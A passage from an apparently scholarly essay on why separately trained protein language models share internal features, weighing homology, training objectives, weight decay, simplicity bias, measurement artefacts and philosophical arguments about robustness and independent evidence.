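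A baseline built from sequence identity would also miss distant relatives. Two proteins can descend from one ancestor and still share so few residues that their identity is no higher than that of unrelated proteins. If two models both place such proteins close together, their agreement would remain after correcting for sequence identity, although homology may still explain it. Chymotrypsin and subtilisin would be a stricter test, because they use the same catalytic arrangement but aren't related. If two models both placed these enzymes close together after controlling for length and composition, common descent couldn't explain the agreement.

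The same confound affects individual features, since a feature specific to one protein family may only reflect homology. One could count how many matched features pick out their proteins no better than an ordinary sequence search does. Agreement between models on the remaining features would be more informative.

### The Umwelt hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues offer a rival to the Platonic explanation, based on the *Umwelt*, a biologist's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the colour red. Bosch and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks, whose Umwelt depends on their architecture, training data and objective. In their account, two systems share representations where these constraints overlap.

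The two hypotheses differ most clearly in how they explain features that models do not share. If all good models converge on reality, an unshared feature is a kind of error that better training should remove, but if each model adapts to its own constraints, the feature may be exactly right for that model. Bosch and colleagues point out that differences in perception among animals are often systematic and useful. Migratory birds, for example, can sense the Earth's magnetic field.

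Bosch and colleagues write about brains and networks for images and text, but their argument applies readily to proteins. They suspect that vision models agree with human brains partly because people took the pictures, chose the labels and designed the networks. Similarly, the main protein language models are all trained on natural sequences to predict amino acids. Their agreement may reflect how similar they are to one another, among the many possible systems that could learn about proteins.

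The existing protein results are inconclusive. Steenwyk found that features unique to one model contained little information about functional sites, which fits the idea that unshared features are mostly noise. But ESM-2 and ESM-3 have such similar constraints that the Umwelt hypothesis also predicts few useful differences between them. The comparison of ESM-2 with RITA fits the Umwelt hypothesis better. ESM-2's features were more structurally local at every depth, a systematic difference that could arise because ESM-2 reads sequences in both directions.

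The disagreement is partly about degree. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be common to all systems, and Huh and colleagues accept that models with different information can align only in part. They still disagree about whether agreement between models would keep growing as the models improve, even when their data and tasks have little in common.

### Tests that change the training data

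Training models on deliberately different data would distinguish between these explanations better than comparing existing models would. The table lists three such experiments and the causes that could still produce agreement in each.

| What the two models learn from | Physics | Selection | Common descent | Sequencing choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of natural families | Yes | Yes | Only distant descent | Yes, if the species are the same |
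| Natural sequences and simulated random chains | Yes | No | No | No |
| Natural sequences and structures without amino acids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

If the models were trained on separate protein families, an explanation based on stored family statistics predicts that they would lose most of their family-specific matches. For example, they could not share a feature for TonB-dependent receptors, but they could share one for beta barrels in general. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that such general features would recur and that the models would agree more as they got larger. The Umwelt hypothesis also predicts agreement on general features, because the models would still share a task and a type of input, but it gives no reason to expect size alone to remove the remaining differences.

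To be convincing, this experiment would need to divide the proteins by superfamily or fold, because families with different names can have a common ancestor. It would also need to divide the species between the two training sets. If half of the families in each set came from *E. coli*, the two models could share a feature for *E. coli*'s preferred amino acids even though they had no family in common.

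Comparing sequence models with a model trained on simulated protein chains would rule out the largest number of alternative explanations. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that a good simulation-trained model and a good sequence model would both represent contacts and the packing of hydrophobic residues. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that the two would agree on whatever both tasks require and continue to differ elsewhere. If the agreement between sequence models came entirely from protein families and databases, sequence models would not agree with the simulation-trained model.

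Training a model on backbone shapes alone, without amino acids, would test whether features depend on sequence statistics. ESM-IF1 and ProteinMPNN can't provide this test because they learn to predict natural sequences. Even a pure structure model would learn from natural proteins, so common descent could still produce agreement. The choice of which species to sequence would matter less, because the bias in structure data towards proteins that crystallise is different from the bias in sequence data towards well-studied species.

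The closest existing result to a test with separate families comes from the open version of ESM-3, whose developers left viral sequences out of the training data. Bigot and colleagues found that the model still has a nativeness axis, whose rank correlation with perplexity is 0.94, and that a linear classifier can separate viral from cellular proteins in its embeddings. So a model does not need to train on viral proteins to place them much as other models do. But ESM-3 learned from the same kinds of cellular proteins as those other models, and the axis is one broad direction. The experiment does not show whether ESM-3's features for particular viral motifs or folds would match those of a model trained on viruses.

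## Explanations from the training method and the measuring tool

Separately trained protein language models could also show matching features for any of three reasons unrelated to proteins or the databases. They all learn to predict amino acids, most are transformers, and researchers compare them with the same few tools.

### What equal predictions imply

If two models make the same predictions, one might expect them to have the same internal representations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove this for a large class of models, up to a linear map, as long as the models choose among enough different outputs. The class covers models whose final step has the form

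$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x) \cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x) \cdot g(y')\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the input's embedding, a vector of $M$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is the vector the model learned for output $y$. In a protein model, $x$ is a sequence with a gap and $y$ is an amino acid that could fill it. Masked and left-to-right text models both have this form.

The proof is short. Suppose that two models, one with $f$ and $g$ and the other with $f'$ and $g'$, always give the same probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of leucine (L) and valine (V) is then also the same in both. The denominators cancel in that ratio, and taking logarithms gives

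$$\big(g(\mathrm{L}) - g(\mathrm{V})\big) \cdot f(x) = \big(g'(\mathrm{L}) - g'(\mathrm{V})\big) \cdot f'(x)$$

Every pair of outputs gives one such equation. Take $M$ pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, meaning that none is a combination of the others. With these differences as the columns of matrices $D$ and $D'$, the equations become

$$D^\top f(x) = D'^\top f'(x), \qquad f(x) = (D^\top)^{-1} D'^\top f'(x)$$

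The matrix in the last equation doesn't depend on $x$, so a single linear map converts every embedding from one model into the corresponding embedding from the other. Every direction in one model therefore has an exact counterpart in the other, regardless of what the models have learned.

The proof requires $M$ independent differences, and therefore at least $M + 1$ outputs. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. Text models usually meet it. GPT-2, for example, has embeddings of roughly a thousand numbers and can output about 50,000 different tokens.

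### Twenty amino acids are too few

Protein models that predict single amino acids fall far short of the diversity condition. The 650-million-parameter ESM-2 has 1,280-dimensional embeddings, according to NVIDIA's configuration of the model. Twenty amino acids give at most 19 independent differences, because the differences between alanine and each of the other 19 determine all the rest. Equal predictions would therefore fix at most 19 of the 1,280 dimensions, about 1.5 per cent. This is a deduction from the theorem, not a published result about ESM-2.

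As a smaller example, suppose a model has embeddings of two numbers and only two outputs, leucine (L) and valine (V), with $g(\mathrm{L}) = (1, 0)$ and $g(\mathrm{V}) = (0, 0)$. The embedding $(2, 5)$ makes leucine $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as valine, and so does $(2, -1)$. The second number could therefore represent anything without changing the prediction. Adding a third amino acid with the vector $(0, 1)$ would make the second number affect the prediction, and the theorem would then apply.

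The design of ESM-2's output layer supports this count. A copy of the model's code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, shows that the layer gives one score per symbol in the model's alphabet. The layer reuses the network's input vectors for those symbols, a practice called weight tying. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* also lists tying as the default. Tying reduces the number of parameters but doesn't add outputs. The alphabet also contains markers and codes for rare residues, but even a few dozen symbols would fix only a few dozen directions. ESM-2 borrows its output layer from the text model RoBERTa, which applies a nonlinear step before the final scores. The theorem then applies to the result of that step and constrains the last-layer embeddings even less directly.

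*All or None* (2024) proves a weaker kind of equivalence that extends the theory to models that fail the diversity condition and to pairs with embeddings of different lengths. ProtGPT2 might meet the original condition, because it predicts chunks of several amino acids and could have more chunks than dimensions. But neither result would explain agreement between ESM-2 and RITA. ESM-2 predicts a residue from the residues on both sides and RITA from those on one side, so even perfect versions of the two models would give different probabilities.

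The objective may still produce agreement because a network has to compute something about the surrounding sequence to fill a gap well, and there may be few efficient ways to do that. However, the theorem doesn't cover the middle layers, where much of that computation takes place.

### Similar predictions with different representations

Real models never make exactly the same predictions, and nearly identical predictions guarantee much less than identical ones. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' outputs can be arbitrarily small while no linear map relates their embeddings. The KL divergence is zero when two models give identical probabilities.

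Nielsen and colleagues construct a model whose embeddings form a circle of clusters, one for each output. A second model has the same clusters in a different order. If the output vectors $g(y)$ are long, both models give almost all the probability to the right output, so the order of the clusters hardly affects the probabilities. In one simulation, they lengthened these vectors from 3 to 18, and the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the embeddings, which is 1 when a linear map relates them, never rose above 0.001.

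They found a similar result with image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in a second network of the same design. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly identical, and the example shows only that networks with different representations can perform about equally well. The embeddings also had only two dimensions, which leaves unusually little room for ten clusters.

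In protein models, this mechanism would matter most at positions where a model is nearly certain of the amino acid, such as a conserved cysteine that binds zinc. Where several amino acids are plausible, their relative probabilities constrain the embedding more, but still only in the directions that affect the output.

Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between predictions, which accounts for differences in the log-probabilities of unlikely outputs. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. The bound is informative only when $2M\varepsilon$ is below 1. With $M = 1{,}280$ dimensions, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.0004. The proof also assumes a form of the diversity condition that ESM-2 can't meet. Even the CIFAR-10 networks were not close enough for the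 bound to be useful. Extending such results to earlier layers would first require an identifiability theorem for those layers, which Nielsen and colleagues describe as an open problem.

### What survives retraining

The training procedure can also determine whether two runs of one network agree. Shi and colleagues prove this for a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input with a matrix $E$ and rebuilds it with a matrix $W$, so that $\hat{x} = WEx$. Replacing $E$ with $VE$ and $W$ with $WV^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix $V$, so more data can't determine $V$.

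Suppose the compressed embedding has one number for disorder and one for hydrophobicity. In run A, $E$ doubles the disorder number and halves the hydrophobicity number, and $W$ reverses both changes. In run B, $E$ halves the disorder number and doubles the hydrophobicity number, and $W$ again reverses both changes. Both runs rebuild the input perfectly, but the distances between proteins depend mostly on disorder in A and mostly on hydrophobicity in B.

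Shi and colleagues show that in an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the quantity $EE^\top - W^\top W$ never changes. The random starting weights therefore determine how much each run stretches its embedding, and distances almost never match exactly between two runs. Weight decay removes this dependence on the starting weights by adding a penalty on their squared size during training. In the example, the penalty for a number that $E$ doubles and $W$ halves is $2^2 + 0.5^2 = 4.25$, compared with $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ if it is left unstretched. Runs with weight decay therefore end with the same distances, up to rotation. All successful runs on the same data share a subspace, with or without weight decay.

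Their experiments with linear autoencoders largely confirmed this. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs met the chosen standard of agreement on distances or nearest neighbours at any finite sample size. Runs with weight decay agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards.

Shi and colleagues also studied two contrastive learners, which learn to distinguish pairs of inputs that belong together from random pairs. In an idealised finite world, learners with two different contrastive losses come to agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. If $D_A$ is a squared distance in one model, the other model's is

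$$D_B = 2\left(1 - e^{-D_A/(2t)}\right)$$

where $t$ is a setting of the loss. With $t = 1$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.26. Their order stays the same, so both models have the same nearest neighbours, but CKA is below 1. This is a proven case of the pattern that Gröger and colleagues propose for real networks, in which models share neighbours without sharing distances.

Several of the predictions failed in trained networks. On CIFAR-5m, a much larger set of small images, weight decay made runs agree on distances, as predicted, in all 96 pairs tested at 250,000 images. But all 96 pairs still agreed on nearest neighbours without weight decay, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that this agreement would be unreliable. The result for contrastive learners held least well. With 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks trained with the two losses disagreed even about nearest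 neighbours. Even in the idealised world, two learners needed about 17 billion examples before they reliably agreed on the order of distances among eight inputs.

None of the six main protein models is a linear autoencoder or a contrastive learner. The first theorem does not apply to ESM-2's shared input and output vectors either, because 33 nonlinear layers separate them in the 650-million-parameter model. Structure-aligned protein language models are closer to the theorem's setting. They pass their embeddings through a linear layer before comparing them with embeddings of structures, and that layer can undo any stretch. For such models, a high CKA score could partly result from weight decay, and two models could score low even if they represent the same information.

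### Simplicity bias

When several rules fit the training data equally well, neural networks tend to learn a simple one, a tendency called simplicity bias. Huh and colleagues give it as one reason models might converge on reality, but it could also make them converge on the same mistake.

Signal peptides may be an example. A network can fill many gaps near the start of a protein by representing "many greasy residues near the start". But some proteins begin with a greasy stretch that anchors them in the membrane and, unlike a signal peptide, is never cut off by the cell. If two models confused these anchors with signal peptides, they would share a feature because the rule is easy to learn, even though it doesn't correctly identify signal peptides.

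Nielsen and colleagues found indirect evidence that the network itself can increase agreement. They trained small networks of different widths on one artificial classification task, with twenty random seeds for each width, and kept those with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Wider networks had more similar predictions and representations. The task and the data-generating process stayed the same, so the increase came from the networks. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that larger models may have inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some solutions, that make their representations more similar. The Platonic hypothesis also predicts more agreement among larger models, so finding such agreement doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

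Simple rules can also be true, so a shared feature's early appearance in training wouldn't show whether simplicity bias explains the agreement. It would be more informative to train protein models on artificial sequences with two planted rules, one simple and one complex, that predict the hidden residues equally well. If networks with different seeds nearly always represented only the simple rule, their agreement would come from simplicity bias. One could then test them on sequences where only the complex rule holds.

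### Shared transformer design

All six main models are transformers, so they may share features that suit this design. For instance, attention heads can copy information between positions, which may explain why ESM-3 and ESM C complete repeated segments similarly. A network without attention might make equally good predictions with different internal components.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, describe how such influences could enter a representation. In their statistical model, the embedding of an input $X$ is

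$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X) \odot M(X)\big) + \eta$$

where $Z(X)$ lists which attributes the input has, $M(X)$ gives their strengths, $A$ contains a direction for each attribute and $\eta$ is noise. The symbol $\odot$ means that each attribute is multiplied by its strength. Only $Z$ is the same for all models. $M$ and $A$ depend on architecture and training, so two models with the same objective can agree more simply because both give the same attributes large strengths. For protein models trained to predict amino acids, those might be attributes that help with prediction and matter little to how proteins work.

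Early protein models showed that architecture can make a visible difference. In *What is a meaningful representation of protein sequences?* (2020), Detlefsen, Hauberg and Boomsma trained a transformer, an LSTM (which reads residues one by one and carries a memory forward) and a ResNet (which combines neighbouring residues through sliding windows) on the same protein sequences. They plotted the embeddings of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin and related antibiotics. When they trained the networks only on this family, the transformer clearly separated the major groups of organisms, but the LSTM and the standard ResNet did not. These differences may not come entirely from architecture. The plots compress each embedding into two dimensions, which can distort distances, and Detlefsen and colleagues warn that retraining a model can also change its representation substantially.

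To isolate the effect of architecture, one would train transformers and another kind of network on the same sequences, with the same task, tokens and weight decay. Each architecture would need several seeds, and the networks compared should predict equally well. If two transformers shared 60 per cent of their features, two networks of the other kind also shared 60 per cent, and a mixed pair shared 45 per cent, the 15-point difference would estimate how much agreement depends on sharing an architecture. The features compared should also have similar frequencies. Bangachev and colleagues found that text models agree more about common words than rare ones, so a difference in feature frequency could look like an effect of architecture.

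### Features in untrained networks

Measuring tools can find meaningful-looking features even in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia text models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features and then used them to predict which words would activate each feature. In many settings, the prediction scores for random and trained networks were similar. The gap was wider for the smallest models than for the largest.

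As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced the input vectors with fresh random noise each time a word appeared. Scores fell nearly to chance, so the features in random networks depended on consistent input vectors. To explain these features, Heap and colleagues suggest that the input may already be a sum of sparse features that a random network preserves, or that the network may itself create or amplify such structure.

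The features did differ in how abstract they were. In random networks, most features responded to one word or a few, even in late layers, while features in trained networks responded to a wider range of words in deeper layers.

Predictors can also perform well on embeddings from random protein networks. Detlefsen and colleagues fitted predictors to embeddings from trained and random networks and compared them with a baseline that used only the amino acid letters. The table shows the results for the LSTM, whose weights they kept fixed while fitting the predictors.

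| Task | Trained LSTM | Random LSTM | Letters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescence of protein variants (correlation) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Stability of protein variants (correlation) | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Type of fold (accuracy) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A random network gives similar sequences similar embeddings, which can be enough to predict how close variants of one protein behave. Recognising the fold of a distant relative required training. Decoding fluorescence from two models is therefore weak evidence that both have learned about it, while decoding the fold is stronger evidence. The result also depends on the network's design, since the random transformer predicted fluorescence no better than the sequence letters alone.

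When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of the smallest ESM-2, SAE features no longer matched any Swiss-Prot concept, so the matches in the real model depended on training. But hundreds of features in the shuffled model were strongly associated with single amino acids.

### Amino acid identity

It isn't surprising that amino acid features survived, because each layer of a transformer adds an update to the existing vector, so information about the input amino acid can persist even if every update is random. If the weights of both ESM-2 and RITA were shuffled, SAEs would probably still find a tryptophan feature in each model, and the two features would be active on the same residues.

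Such features would account for only a small share of a dictionary like Simon and Zou's, since hundreds out of 10,240 is less than a tenth. But amino acid identity can also produce moderate correlations between features that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose that 10 per cent of residues are leucine. Feature $a$ in one model is active on the half of them that lie in helices, and feature $b$ in another is active on the half that are buried inside the protein. Suppose also that being in a helix and being buried are independent. Each feature is active on 5 per cent of residues, and both are active on 2.5 per cent, so their correlation is

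$$r = \frac{0.025 - 0.05^2}{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.47$$

This is close to the average of about 0.46 that Steenwyk's figures for ESM-2 and ESM-3 imply. A correlation of that size needs a control for amino acid identity, although the similarity between the two numbers doesn't show that amino acid identity is why the models' features match.

Instead of shuffling only among residues with the same amino acid, one can subtract from each activation the feature's average activation on that amino acid:

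$$\tilde a_i = a_i - \bar a_{\text{aa}(i)}$$

where $\text{aa}(i)$ is the amino acid at residue $i$. The correlation between $\tilde a$ and $\tilde b$ in the example is zero, because within leucine the two features are independent. If both features instead tracked leucines in helices, the correlation would remain high.

A second control is to train SAEs on random-weight copies of both models and match their features by the same rule. If 78 per cent of features matched in the trained models and 10 per cent in the random copies, training would account for most of the agreement. If 60 per cent matched in the random copies, most of the agreement could come from the input and the SAE. Heap and colleagues found that random weights gave results closer to the trained model's when they had the same average size and spread as the trained weights. The random copies should therefore keep the same average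 and spread, as otherwise the control may underestimate how much agreement arises without training.

### Annotation bias

Researchers often describe two models' features with the same database labels. This can make the models appear to agree, because features with the same label can differ, as ESM-2's three kinase features do. Swiss-Prot labels also cover fewer than a fifth of the features that Simon and Zou found, so two models could share every labelled concept and still differ in most of their features.

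Even the overlap between lists of labelled concepts can be misleading. Simon and Zou found at most 143 of 433 concepts in any layer. If two models each detected 143 concepts at random, they would have about $143^2/433 \approx 47$ in common, a third of each list. The real overlap would probably be larger even if the features matched no more closely, because some concepts are common and have distinctive sequences that almost any model would detect.

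The same problem affects Steenwyk's finding that features unique to one model contain little information about functional sites. A feature can score well on this test only for sites that someone has annotated. If ESM-3 had a unique feature for a kind of site that biologists have not yet described, the feature would score poorly.

Automatic descriptions don't avoid this bias. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe a feature from the Swiss-Prot information for 40 proteins that activated the feature to different degrees. Using the same language model to describe features in two protein models could make different features seem alike, because it may use the same biological terms for both. It is safer to match features by their activations before looking at any labels, and then compare match rates for labelled and unlabelled features.

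### Structure that sparse autoencoders may miss

SAE comparisons also leave out whatever the SAEs don't capture. One can look for such structure with a Gram matrix, which compares the embeddings of all pairs of residues in a protein. For each residue, one subtracts the protein's average embedding and scales the result to length 1, which gives a vector $\tilde x_i$. The matrix contains the inner products

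$$G_{ij} = \tilde x_i \cdot \tilde x_j$$

A feature that is either on or off produces a grid in this matrix, because all the residues that activate it resemble one another. A feature that rotates steadily along the chain produces diagonal stripes instead.

An informal analysis of the 300-million-parameter ESM C found such stripes in long alpha helices, where residues seven positions apart had especially similar embeddings. The geometry of a helix could explain this, because each residue faces 100 degrees further around the helix than the one before. If a model represents that direction as a point on a circle, the similarity between residues $i$ and $j$ is $\cos(100^\circ \times (i - j))$, which is 0.50 for residues three positions apart, 0.77 for four and 0.94 for seven.

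Two models could share such a circle even if their SAEs divided it differently and the individual features matched poorly. The similarity in ESM C also faded slowly along each helix. This may be because the embeddings also contain information about position, which an SAE might separate out, or because the plane containing the circle rotates along the chain. If the plane rotates, no small set of fixed directions would describe the helix well.

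Gram matrices also need a random control. A model could simply assign a random vector to each distinct sequence of six amino acids. For a protein with two identical domains, its Gram matrix would have a clear diagonal stripe where the domains correspond. Two such models with different random vectors would have almost identical matrices, although neither would have learned anything about proteins.

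Structure that an SAE misses could make the reported agreement between two models too low or too high. Bangachev and colleagues found that SAE features of image and text models often agreed more than the original embeddings did. They interpret this as evidence that models share a sparse set of attributes. But an SAE discards what it can't reconstruct, and the models may differ most in that part. One could check this by subtracting each SAE's reconstruction from the embeddings and testing how well a linear map predicts one model's remainder from the other's.

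The table lists what each explanation predicts and an experiment that would control for it.

| Explanation of the agreement | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Equal predictions fix the final representation | Agreement is limited to directions that affect the output, at most 19 for twenty amino acids | Remove those directions from both models and compare again |
| Weight decay | Retrained models agree on distances with weight decay but less without it; they share subspaces either way | Retrain with and without weight decay |
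| Simplicity bias | Models share simple rules even where these are wrong | Test sequences on which the simple rule fails |
| Shared transformer design | Two transformers agree more than a transformer and another network | Train several designs on the same data and task, with several seeds each |
| Amino acid identity | Correlations disappear among residues with the same amino acid | Subtract each feature's average activation for each amino acid |
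| SAEs find features in any network | Random-weight copies match almost as often as trained models | Match SAE features between random-weight copies |
| Annotation bias | Models appear to agree more on labels than on the residues that activate their features | Match features by activation before using labels |
| SAEs discard the parts that differ | The remainders agree less than the SAE features | Compare what the SAEs fail to reconstruct |

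## What agreement between models is evidence for

Suppose that ESM-2 and RITA turn out to share a feature for residues that bind ATP, the molecule that powers many reactions in the cell. It is tempting to conclude that both models have learned a fact about proteins. That inference has three premises:

1. The separately trained models contain the same feature.
2. They would be unlikely to share it unless it tracked a real property of proteins.
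3. That property is the one researchers have named, in this case binding ATP.

The inference depends on all three premises, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each is 80 per cent likely and they are independent, all three hold with probability $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$.

Whether the models contain the same feature depends on the matching test. For example, a test that accepts a correlation of 0.5 can match a feature for all kinases with a feature for one kinase subfamily. Comparing more models doesn't fix a loose test, because each new comparison uses the same test. Even with a good test, a match doesn't establish the other two premises.

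### Robustness analysis

Philosophers of science call an inference from agreement between models a robustness argument. The modern debate began with *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). Every model of an animal population involves simplifications, so Levins proposed building several models with different, independent simplifications and trusting the results they share.

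Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) extended the idea to measurements and experiments. If $m$ independent methods each fail with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $p^m$. Three methods that each fail 20 per cent of the time would fail together less than 1 per cent of the time.

Wimsatt also gave an example of models that only seemed independent. Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, which is natural selection between groups of organisms instead of between individuals. Almost all of the models implied that group selection rarely matters, but in Wade's experiments with flour beetles, it could overpower individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Wade found five unrealistic assumptions that many of the models shared, each unfavourable to group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions,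 and five models made all five.

The biologists who built those models included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so having different developers did not make the models independent. The same could be true of protein language models from different laboratories, since nearly all are transformers trained on overlapping databases.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected to the whole method. If at least one model in a set is true, anything that all the models imply is true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence. Comparing models with each other also adds no observations of the world.

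This objection applies only partly to protein language models, because they learn from data, so a feature they share can contain information about natural sequences. If two models trained on the same sequences share a feature, it probably doesn't depend on the choice of model, but it could still reflect a bias in those sequences.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, defended Levins by arguing that the method discovers conditional statements. His example is a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model of the two populations, the ratio of average predators to average prey is

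$$\rho = \frac{rb}{m}$$

where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators and $b$ is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the ratio falls and prey become relatively more common. If the environment can support at most $K$ prey, and $a$ is the rate at which predators capture them, the ratio becomes

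$$\rho = \frac{r(abK - m)}{aKm}$$

This ratio also falls when $r$ decreases and $m$ increases. The next step is to find which structure shared by the models produces the result. Here, the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. So the pesticide will favour the prey in any population with this structure, provided nothing else interferes. Whether a real population has this structure is a separate question, which observation can answer best.

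A similar conditional for proteins would be that if a network is trained to predict amino acids in natural sequences, it learns a feature for ATP-binding residues. This is a claim of architectural universality, and agreement among many different networks would support it. But all these networks learn from sequences that reflect both the chemistry of proteins and the contents of the databases, and agreement alone can't show which one produces the feature.

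Climate science faces a similar problem. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examined arguments that when climate models agree on a hypothesis about future climate, it is likely to be true, or scientists should at least be significantly more confident in it. She concluded that the models of the time didn't meet the conditions these arguments require. Dethier describes this as the apparent consensus among philosophers, but attributes the problem to relying on agreement rather than to the models, and expects that the models can be used in more informative ways. Protein researchers have an advantage because they can make a mutated protein and measure its properties, whereas climate scientists can't yet observe the future climate they are predicting.

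### How much a second model adds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much agreement can depend on independence. Suppose there is a probability of 0.2 that a feature tracks a real property. Otherwise it is an artefact, which here means a product of shared ancestry, uneven sequencing or the training method. A model learns the feature with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.3 if it is an artefact. By Bayes' rule, finding the feature in one model raises the probability that it is real to

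$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.16}{0.40} = 0.40$$

Finding it in two independent models raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8^2}{0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.3^2} = \frac{0.128}{0.200} = 0.64$$

If the models are fully dependent, the second has the feature whenever the first does, so it adds no information and the probability stays at 0.40. The difference grows with the number of models. Six independent models that all had the feature would raise the probability to 0.99, while six fully dependent ones would leave it at 0.40.

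Real pairs of models probably fall between these extremes. A simple way to represent shared data is to suppose that the second model repeats the first model's result with probability $c$ and otherwise learns independently. The table covers several values of $c$ and two other kinds of second model. Its middle columns give the probability that the second model has the feature, given that the first does.

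| Second model | If the feature is real | If it is an artefact | Probability that it is real, if both models have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ($c = 0$) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Partly dependent ($c = 0.25$) | 0.85 | 0.475 | 0.54 |
| Partly dependent ($c = 0.5$) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Partly dependent ($c = 0.75$) | 0.95 | 0.825 | 0.43 |
| Fully dependent ($c = 1$) | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Shares all artefacts but learns real properties independently | 0.80 | 1 | 0.35 |
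| Trained on simulated chains, so rarely shares artefacts | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

In the second-to-last row, agreement lowers the probability that the feature is real from 0.40 to 0.35. The second model shares every artefact, so it is certain to have the feature if the feature is an artefact, but has only an 80 per cent chance of learning it if it is real. Agreement is therefore slight evidence that the feature is an artefact. This could happen if two models learned from the same biased database but one was too small to learn some of the real properties.

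Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that agreement can mislead even when two lines of evidence rest on different methods. In their example, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, and the murderer has blond hair and type A blood. Each trait occurs in 60 per cent of the La Jolla suspects and 40 per cent of the others, so either one alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50 to 60 per cent. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so together the traits lower the probability to 33 per cent. The hair and blood tests use different methods, but the traits are not independent among the suspects.

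Multiplying the evidence from two models, as in the first row of the table, assumes that they are independent both if the feature is real and if it is an artefact. Stegenga and Menon point out that researchers often can't tell whether such conditions hold. Harris (2021) argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that the independence that one prominent defence of robustness relies on is unfeasible. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts that the condition fails but argues that demonstrating robustness still has benefits.

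A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it shares a weakness. Stegenga and Menon describe how Oswald Avery and his colleagues used six kinds of evidence in 1944 to argue that DNA can transfer traits between bacteria. Critics replied that all six relied on the same purified sample, which might have contained traces of protein. The objection was reasonable, although biologists later accepted that DNA was responsible. Similarly, a feature that ESM-2 shares with ESM-3, a model from the same lineage, may well be real even if their agreement adds little evidence for it.

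Schupbach argues in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that useful diversity should not be defined as probabilistic independence, and he outlines an alternative based on eliminating rival explanations. By this standard, a second model is useful when it would probably lack the feature if a particular rival explanation were true. In the last row of the table, for example, a learner trained on simulated chains would rarely share artefacts of sequence databases, so its agreement would raise the probability from 0.40 to 0.91. A model with a new architecture but the same data would be less useful for ruling out database artefacts, but it could show whether the feature depends on the transformer design.

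### What a shared feature represents

Even if a shared feature tracks something real, what it tracks might not be ATP binding. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that alignment between models can't settle what they represent, because of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes a mistake. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and there was no mistake.

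ATP binding raises the same problem. Many proteins bind ATP with a P-loop, a short stretch with the pattern GxxxxGK followed by S or T, where x can be any amino acid. A feature that is active on P-loops could represent an ATP-binding site, or a motif that related proteins have inherited, whether or not a particular copy still binds anything. It could also represent binding to either ATP or GTP, since some P-loops bind GTP, a similar molecule, instead. Adams and colleagues found both generic and family-specific features in ESM-2, so a general binding feature and a family motif are both plausible.

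In most natural proteins with a P-loop, the motif and the binding site occur together. A feature that tracks the motif will therefore be active on nearly the same residues as one that tracks the binding site, and the same is true of its match in RITA. Adding more models trained on natural proteins would not show which one the feature tracks, because all of them would learn from the same correlation.

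*The Concept of Representation in ML* links this problem to the finding by Gröger and colleagues that larger networks can appear more aligned by chance. But the two problems need different solutions. Shuffling the data can expose chance agreement, but the correlation between P-loops and ATP binding is not due to chance, so it would remain after any such correction.

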